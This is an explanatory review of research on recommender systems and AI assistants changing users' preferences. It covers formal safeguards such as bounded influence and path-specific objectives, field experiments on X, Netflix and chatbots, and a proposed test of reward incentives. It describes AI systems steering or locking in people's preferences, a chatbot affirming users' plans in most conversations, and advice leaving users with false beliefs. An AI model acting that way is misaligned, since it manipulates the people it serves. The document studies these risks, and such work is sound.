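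A system with **a one-step horizon** leaves Bob in whichever state it finds him. It is also hard to tell whether a system's horizon is really one step. In 2016, YouTube chose videos one at a time, but it chose each by how long it expected the viewer's whole session to last, so the prediction already included what would happen later. A company in this position shows the videos with the best predictions, retrains its model on the results, and repeats. Carroll and colleagues show that this amounts to policy iteration, a standard method for solving long-horizon planning problems. With accurate enough predictions and a stable audience, the system ends up behaving as if it planned ahead. Real recommenders don't fully meet either condition, so how far this happens in practice is an open question.

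**Privileged reward** can solve Bob's case completely. If the designer picks the Bob who dislikes conspiracy videos, the feed leaves him alone even if he has already come to like them, and he recovers. But if the designer picks the ambitious Derek, the assistant makes him miserable. In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed using what people would want if they knew more and thought faster as the target. Nobody can observe such a person, and if the designer guesses wrong, the assistant keeps pursuing the wrong target even if the actual person objects.

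### Why a total ban on influence is unattractive

A ban on influence does well in the table. The assistant may use only policies that make each sequence of preferences as likely as it is under the do-nothing policy π_noop, and it picks the one with the highest real-time reward. It can't convert Bob or keep him converted. In most of the examples, though, the only policy that meets the condition is doing nothing.

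The loss is largest where people use an assistant in order to change. In this model θ includes beliefs and moods as well as tastes, so a maths tutor changes θ whenever a pupil understands something that alters how she rates the next exercise. The ban would rule out any lesson that had this effect. A therapy chatbot would have to leave an anxious user as anxious as she would have been without it. Carroll and colleagues note that in education and therapy beneficial influence may be the main reason to build the system at all. Kanwal and Tran make the same point about existing institutions, such as schools that try to instil fairness and self-control and public health services that try to make people want to stop smoking.

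The ban also makes the way a person's preferences would develop without the assistant the standard for how they should develop, so it doesn't help someone who would otherwise stay stuck.

### Changes that every version of a person prefers

Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that permits some influence without asking the designer to decide which version of a person is right. They call a policy π unambiguously desirable if

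EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ the person could reach,

where EU_θ(π) is the expected total reward of π when the person with preferences θ rates every step. Among the policies that pass, the assistant picks one that it could not improve for one version without making it worse for another.

Real-time reward can fail this test badly. Suppose a person rates a step at 5 if the assistant leaves her alone and 0 if it influences her. After being influenced, she rates everything 20 points higher, so the ratings become 25 and 20. Both versions of her would rather be left alone. Over two steps, leaving her alone earns 10, while influencing her first and then leaving her alone earns 0 + 25 = 25. An assistant that maximises real-time reward will therefore influence her, which neither version of her wants and the unanimity rule forbids.

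The rule still allows help in some cases, such as when Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor as a cook and Taylor as a teacher would each prefer their own career, but both would agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the assistant may encourage either career.

The drawback is that any version of a person can veto what the assistant does. Bob's old self vetoes every conspiracy video, which is what most people would want, but the tired Diana vetoes every nudge from her fitness app. In both cases the rule permits only inaction. Even versions that only manipulation could produce get a veto. Suppose Bob would stay a conspiracy theorist even without the videos. An assistant that offered him good evidence would fail the test, because Bob the conspiracy theorist doesn't want it. The rule prevents the assistant from causing lock-in, but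 it can also stop the assistant from helping someone out of it.

The rule also permits some harmful changes. For example, it lets the assistant frighten the man who drinks too little water. Whatever his target, he would rather drink two units than one, so every version of him approves. The anxiety doesn't count against the plan because the rule compares the two outcomes using each version's preferences and doesn't take into account which version he would rather be.

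Stuart Russell, whose warning about systems that make people easier to satisfy started much of this work, co-wrote the paper. All eight rules it examines either allow some undesirable influence or are too cautious to be useful, and Russell and his colleagues doubt that any definition of optimal behaviour exists once preferences can change. They remain cautiously optimistic because people regularly help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of changing selves, and they suggest aiming for assistants whose trade-offs are acceptable in the same sense. That goal is reasonable, but it doesn't give a designer a way to test whether a particular assistant has met it.

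### Leaving preferences out of the calculation

Another approach keeps the ordinary reward but ignores the part of it that an assistant would earn by changing the person. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, divide the world into ordinary and "delicate" parts. A part, such as political beliefs, is delicate if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it.

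One way to avoid preference lock-in is to diagram the causal paths from the assistant's action to its reward and remove those that pass through the person's preferences. In practice, the designer works out what the person's preferences would be after some default action and scores every plan by those preferences. If the default is to do nothing, a plan to show the unconverted Bob n videos scores −100n, so the assistant never gains by converting him.

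The paper's example is an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific agent scores the short way as if the person were still there, so it goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way. This flexibility is often useful, but it also allows lock-in to persist. A feed of this kind would not convert Bob, but if a friend had converted him and the feed scored the videos by his present preferences, it would go on showing them and keep his preferences that way.

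Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, where people become more interested in whatever they see. The test used ten types of user and ten types of article. The method slowed the drift in people's interests but did not stop it. It did not meaningfully reduce the accuracy of the recommendations, and it added less than 15% to the training time. Even a recommender that chose articles at random changed people's interests somewhat, and an accurate one changed them faster because it kept showing people the same topics.

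The authors therefore add a condition called stability, which requires that side effects on the delicate part be unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political preferences might be fairly stable, since they already withstand pressure from many directions. But they note that the most interesting content for someone might happen to radicalise her, and then a system with no incentive to change her would do so anyway. Another difficulty is that, over more than one step, experiments alone cannot measure the effects the method needs, so the designer must rely on simulation or further assumptions.

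### Keeping preferences where they are

Dean and Morgenstern take the opposite approach and reward a recommender for leaving people's tastes unchanged. Their model represents a taste p and an item q as directions, and the user's enjoyment is p·q, which is 1 when the two directions coincide. After each recommendation her taste becomes

p + η (p·q) q, rescaled to length 1,

where η measures how impressionable she is. If the recommender wants only her enjoyment, its task is almost trivial. It can keep showing any item that she likes even slightly, and her taste will come round to it.

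Always showing her the item closest to her taste can still shift it. Suppose her taste is at 0° and the only two films are at 30° and −30°. With η = 0.1, showing her only the first film moves her taste to about 25° after 20 viewings. If the recommender picks between the films at random with equal probability, their pulls cancel on average and her taste stays near 0°. Dean and Morgenstern prove that a suitable mix works whenever the range of items is rich enough and people become less impressionable over time. The total shortfall from perfect stability then grows only logarithmically with the number of recommendations, whereas it grows linearly if the system always shows the closest item.

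In this example, each film in the mix gives her an enjoyment of about 0.87, while a system that moved her taste to one film would bring her enjoyment close to 1. She therefore loses fairly little enjoyment when the system doesn't steer her. The system must also discover her original taste, and every film it shows her to do so changes that taste a little. Dean and Morgenstern give conditions under which the system can still learn her original taste.

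The drawback is lock-in. In the model, only recommendations change people's tastes, so keeping a taste fixed is the same as not manipulating it. In real life they differ, because other things change tastes too. Suppose a friend's enthusiasm moves her taste to 20°. If the system keeps recommending the same even mix of films, it will pull her back to about 8° after another 20 viewings.

### Putting a limit on influence

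Between a ban and a free hand lie the two caps that Kanwal and Tran proposed in 2026, under the name bounded influence. At each step t they measure

Δ(t) = d(E[θ_t | π], E[θ_t | π₀]),

the distance between the average preferences that a person would have under the assistant's policy π and under a baseline policy π₀. A policy is acceptable only if Δ(t) never exceeds a limit δ_max and the sum of Δ(t) over all steps stays within a budget B.

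The rule treats steering and lock-in alike. If she would have drifted from curry to fish under the baseline, keeping her on curry uses up the budget just as pushing her towards something new would. The rule also allows a tutor some influence, especially if the baseline is a human tutor.

But the formula has two weaknesses. First, it counts a lasting change again at every step. If B is 10 and one cookery lesson permanently moves her taste by 0.5, the lesson alone uses up the budget in 20 steps. Over a long enough period, any fixed budget rules out lasting influence, even if she welcomes it. Second, the formula compares averages, so an assistant that pushed her far to the political left or far to the right with equal probability could leave her average position unchanged and use none of the budget.

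Kanwal and Tran leave others to set the limits and the baseline, and they concede that a baseline of doing nothing is inadequate where existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. They combine the budget with other constraints. One is that an assistant should not increase a person's factual errors about matters that shape her preferences. This would help to distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, which has identical numbers, because conspiracy videos give him false beliefs and a nudge to exercise gives her none. Another is that the person should endorse the whole course of events, judged by the preferences she ends up with. Bob would readily do so after his conversion, so this constraint adds little protection against steering.

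### Asking people how they want to change

Ashton and Franklin object that penalties for unnatural shifts and path-specific objectives both fail to account for changes in preference that people welcome. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A recommender that brought about this change would help that author, while one that prevented it would keep the author in an unwanted taste.

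*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of wish. A meta-preference is about what a person's preferences are or will be, as when she enjoys a trashy film but wishes she didn't. A preference-change preference is about how those preferences form. For example, she may be glad to acquire a taste by practice but object to acquiring the same taste through a hidden technique. Some regulation already protects preferences of the second kind. The 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act prohibited systems that use subliminal techniques to distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes physical or psychological harm. That rule would not cover a feed that openly showed Bob videos until he liked them, because the feed would use no subliminal technique and might not cause him either kind of harm.

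Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender should warn a user when an item is likely to change her preferences and ask whether she minds, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. It could also tell her what it thinks she likes, so that she could correct it if, say, it had inferred a love of 1970s musicals from one odd weekend. Her corrections would help when the system pursues a frozen target, as long as she had not already changed to fit it. The warning would be harder to provide, because the recommender would have to predict how an item will affect this user, whereas a film rating only describes what is in the film.

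The answer also depends on when the system asks. Bob would refuse in advance to become a conspiracy theorist, but would approve of the change once it had happened. Diana, when rested, might agree to nudges on her tired days. Alice expressed a wish about her own later wishes when she told her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. If the assistant obeys, it locks her into that earlier choice, as she asked. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak wish about one's preferences should not automatically override a strong preference, but they give no way to weigh the two.

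The wishes also have to limit what the assistant may do, as they do in Kanwal and Tran's scheme. Suppose the designer only adds them to the score, and Bob gives becoming a conspiracy theorist a one-off rating of −1,000, on top of his dislike of the first video. With his earlier ratings, a feed that maximises real-time reward would gain 100(n − 2) − 1,000 by showing him videos for n steps. This is positive from the thirteenth step on, so the penalty delays the gain from converting him but does not prevent it.

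Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender bound by people's wishes about their own preferences could try to change those wishes first. These wishes tend to be more stable than ordinary preferences, though an event such as a serious illness can alter them. Ashton and Franklin leave for further research the question of how easily a recommender could change them.

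## What has been observed in people and deployed systems

Most of the evidence so far comes from theorems and simulated users, but Stuart Russell's warning about algorithms that make people more predictable is about real people. In his book *Human Compatible*, he counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. In a 2021 forum post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff accepted that algorithms could in principle change people in this way but doubted that they were doing so yet, because changing people is hard and an algorithm would probably gain much more by showing them what they already click on.

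The warning combines three claims: what a system shows people can change what they want, deployed systems reduce the variety of what people try or want, and they do so because their training rewards it. Good experiments now support the claim that systems can shift opinions, usually by small amounts. The evidence on variety is mixed, and the largest recent experiment found a slight increase. Almost no public research tests whether training rewards are the cause.

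### Ratings that lean towards the recommendation

*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* reports laboratory experiments from 2013 in which people watched television programmes and rated them straight afterwards. Their ratings moved towards the rating that a recommender had displayed, and moved more when the displayed rating was further off. The size of the effect depended on how reliable people thought the recommender was, so they were not just repeating a number they had seen.

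Suppose an app predicts that the diner will give a curry 8 out of 10. She would have said 6, but after seeing the prediction she says 7. The app's error is now 1 point instead of 2, so its prediction looks more accurate, although her enjoyment of curry may not have changed.

Seeing something often can also make people like it more. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) describes an experiment in which people rated the shapes of fictitious products as more attractive the more often they had seen them. The effect was smaller, at 0.03 points per extra exposure, when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. But longer exposure doesn't guarantee a larger change. In *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (2022), four weeks of music recommendations only slightly changed listeners' openness to the music and their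 associations with it. The variety of the recommendations made no detectable difference.

A recommendation can also change what people choose by giving them information. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, using MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but does not stream them. For each of more than 1,000 users, they randomly split the 750 films the site ranked highest into three groups. The site recommended films from the first group, asked the user what she expected of films in the second without recommending them, and did neither for the third. Over six months, users watched about 3% of the films in the first group, 1.4% of the films they were only asked about, and 1.2% of the films in the third group.

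When users were unsure about a film, the recommendation made them surer, moved their expectations towards the site's prediction, and made them more likely to look up the film's details. This fits preference discovery. However, the television experiments suggest that a user's rating after watching the film would also lean towards the prediction, so a rating that matches the prediction doesn't prove that the user has discovered a preference.

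### Opinions that move, and opinions that don't

Suggestions can also shift social and political opinions. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people in two experiments wrote about a public issue while an AI system offered biased ways to finish their sentences. In a survey afterwards, their opinions had moved towards the system's position, and most of them did not notice. People also defer to AI on simple judgements. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI system's answer. They changed their answer 33% of the time when the two answers differed and 0.3% when they matched.

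Real money may make people harder to persuade. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some got no advice. Of the 572 participants, about a quarter served as advisers. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect, since the margin of error for the chatbot's effect runs from a fall of about £10 to a rise of about £1 compared with no advice.

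The chatbot seems to have adapted to the participants more than they adapted to it. When the researchers asked it directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. As an adviser, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers.

The strongest evidence that a deployed system shifts opinions comes from X, formerly Twitter. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm made opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. For example, 25% of those who switched called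 the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who did not. Switching did not change their party allegiance or their dislike of the other party.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to the accounts people follow. The algorithm promoted conservative posts, and some users began to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed. This resembles lock-in, because the algorithm's influence lasted after it had stopped choosing the posts.

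In an earlier study, during the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones and detected no effect on political attitudes. Given the asymmetry, this shows that removing the algorithm did not undo any influence it had already had, but not that there had been none. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out another weakness of such tests. A chronological feed still contains posts that other people found through the algorithm and shared, so the two groups differ less than they seem to.

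For *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with a video platform in India, similar to TikTok, to replace the personalised feed with random posts for 2 million users, while 6 million kept the usual feed. Over a month, the treated users saw 27% fewer posts that were abusive towards minorities, but they became 18% more likely to share each one they did see. A survey of more than 8,000 users found no difference in political attitudes. Kalra concludes that the users' tastes are largely fixed. However, these users had already spent time on the personalised feed, so any change it had caused might have lasted through the experiment.

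Changing what an algorithm promotes can move attitudes a little. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 9,386 people installed a browser extension that either left their Facebook, X and Reddit feeds alone or altered them with one of five ranking methods. The methods favoured, for example, posts that both Democrats and Republicans would value. Over six months, the altered feeds reduced an index of hostility between the parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other narrowed by 1.5 points, about as much as it has typically widened in two and a half years. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and many participants did not answer the final survey.

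None of the feed experiments tested whether people became easier to predict or to satisfy. Switching on X's algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, but that could just mean it served people's existing tastes better.

### Whether personalisation narrows what people try

Studies of variety often disagree, partly because they measure different things. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes how recommenders can lead each person to try more while everyone's choices become more alike. Suppose four friends each cook two dishes that none of the others cooks, and an app then gives all four the same recipe for okra curry. Each now cooks three dishes. But if they cook all their dishes equally often, okra curry makes up a third of the group's dinners, whereas before no dish made up more than an eighth.

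On Netflix, recent improvements to the recommender seem to have slightly widened both kinds of variety. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment on 8.56 million subscribers over 60 days in 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix released during the period. The second group played 1.2% more distinct titles and spent 0.37% more time watching. An index of how concentrated viewing was on a few titles fell by 1.2%. The improved recommender showed the most popular 5% of titles less and moderately popular ones more, but made little difference to the least popular half.

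The researchers all worked at Netflix. Their experiment compared a recommender with a slightly older one, so it can't show how people would choose without any recommender. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) gives part of the answer, using a statistical model of Netflix viewing. It estimates that random recommendations would cut engagement by 16% and barely increase variety, while lists of popular titles or an older personalisation method would greatly reduce variety. On the Indian platform, random posts made feeds more varied, but people spent 35% less time there.

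Both Netflix studies measured what people watched, not what they had come to want. Someone who plays more titles may still be settling into a single genre. Subscribers who got the improved recommender chose slightly more of what they watched from its suggestions, so it had more influence over what they discovered.

Evidence on AI advice is thinner. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), a study with 1,600 participants, people who made a series of decisions with a system that limited their available actions earned more than people working alone and more than the AI system alone. This supports the argument that having fewer options can help someone who makes mistakes. But the study compared rewards within the task, so it doesn't show whether people learned less about the options they never tried, as the assistive bandit would predict. Direct experiments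 on whether AI advice makes people explore less seem to be lacking.

### Handing decisions to a chatbot

People can also lose some control over their choices by asking a system to choose for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. Claude models rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, replace their moral judgements or take over their personal decisions.

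Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the chatbot might badly distort someone's beliefs, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software, the most common subject. Signs that harm had occurred were rarer still. People seemed to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that the chatbot had drafted, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me".

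These figures probably understate the harm, since people who regret taking advice may never return to say so. The researchers also looked at each conversation separately, so they could not see whether anyone's wants narrowed over months. In most of the conversations they flagged, people themselves asked for verdicts, scripts or reassurance. Someone who sends whatever the chatbot drafts has become more predictable to it by handing over the decision, without the chatbot steering her.

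### What the systems are rewarded for

An effect on people doesn't show why a system produces it. In the discussion under zdgroff's post, a commenter called reallyeli offered a simpler explanation than Russell's. People click on extreme political content, so an algorithm that maximises clicks shows it to them, and they become more extreme as a by-product. Under this explanation, the algorithm would show the same content even if nobody's opinions ever changed. Both explanations predict much the same feed and the same drift in opinions.

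Sharma and colleagues provide rare evidence about rewards in a deployed system. Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. A company that trained directly on these ratings would therefore risk rewarding potentially harmful behaviour. Ratings were well below average when people had acted on the chatbot's advice and showed signs of regret. They were above average when people had adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they had not noticed that the beliefs were false.

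Anthropic does not train on raw ratings alone, so the researchers also tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the chatbot to take over someone's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and scored them with the preference model. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set did not change the share of harmful answers much, so on these prompts the preference model gave the chatbot little incentive either to take over people's judgement or to avoid doing so. But because the test scored single answers, it could not show whether training rewards a system for what a person comes to want later. Without such a reward, the system would have no incentive to steer what that person wants.

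If platforms gained engagement by making users hostile to the other party, a feed that reduced hostility should also reduce use. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, daily time fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. These results give little support to a general link between hostility and use, although a system could still gain by changing people in other ways.

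Outsiders usually can't see what a company trains its system to maximise, how far into the future the training counts results, or what internal tests have found. Aridor and colleagues say that Netflix's recommender optimises for signals such as plays and thumbs-up ratings, as proxies for keeping members in the long run. This description doesn't show how much credit a recommendation receives for what a subscriber watches a month later, or whether that credit includes viewing that happens only because her taste has changed. Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment a few months after X published its source code, but they still had to collect posts from participants' browsers to learn what the algorithm promoted.

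Some companies have used reinforcement learning, which can credit an action for its later results. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that it had brought significant gains in work led by companies including YouTube and Meta. They also noted that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences happens in practice.

### A comparison that would separate incentive from side effect

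zdgroff suggested letting one group of people use a recommender and another group not, then putting both in the same environment to see whether the first had become more predictable. This would measure the effect, but, as reallyeli replied, it would not reveal why the algorithm caused it. For that, a company would need to train the same system twice, with and without credit for what users come to want later.

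The simplest version without credit would count only the next click. But that would also remove good reasons to plan ahead, such as avoiding clickbait that drives readers away, so the two systems could differ for reasons unrelated to steering. A better control would still plan far ahead but, similar to the path-specific method described earlier, would score later clicks by the preferences a user would probably have developed with a default feed. The comparison would then depend on how well the company could predict those preferences.

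The company would assign users at random to the default feed or to one of the two trained systems. After several months, it would survey them outside the app and show all of them the same randomly chosen items. Suppose it measured the share of users who preferred politics to sport. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| Explanation | Default feed | Trained without credit | Trained with credit |
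|---|---|---|---|
| Side effect only | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Incentive only | 40% | 40% | 55% |
| Both | 40% | 50% | 65% |

In the last row, recommending in itself shifts 10 users in every 100 towards politics, and credit for later preferences shifts another 15.

The common set of items would also separate the incentive to make people predictable from the incentive to make them easy to satisfy. Suppose a reader at first clicks on half of all political headlines, so a forecaster can be right only half the time. If she later clicks on 10% of them, the forecaster can be right 90% of the time, but she has become harder to satisfy. If she clicks on 90%, she is both more predictable and easier to satisfy. A system scored on correct forecasts would gain equally from either change, while one scored on clicks would gain only if she clicked more.

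A company could try a cheaper test before involving any users. reallyeli proposed offering an algorithm a choice between an item that people are likely to click on and one that fewer would click on but that polarises those who do. Suppose 40% of users would click on the first item and 20% on the second, and everyone who clicks on the second becomes 5 percentage points more likely to click on each later item. Choosing the polarising item loses an average of 0.2 clicks per user now and gains 0.01 for each later item, so it produces more clicks overall only if the system's objective includes more than 20 later items. A system trained without credit for changed preferences should always choose the first item.

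In the full experiment, the company would have to avoid repeatedly retraining the version without credit on its users' later behaviour, or choosing among variants by users' clicks over a month, because either could bring the incentive back. It would also have to keep track of people who stopped using the service, because a system can make its audience more predictable by driving some people away. Each group would need about 1,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.12 standard deviations, the size of the shift in opinions on X, and about 17,000 for a difference of 0.03, the size of the change in party hostility. Netflix's experiment was hundreds of times larger than that.
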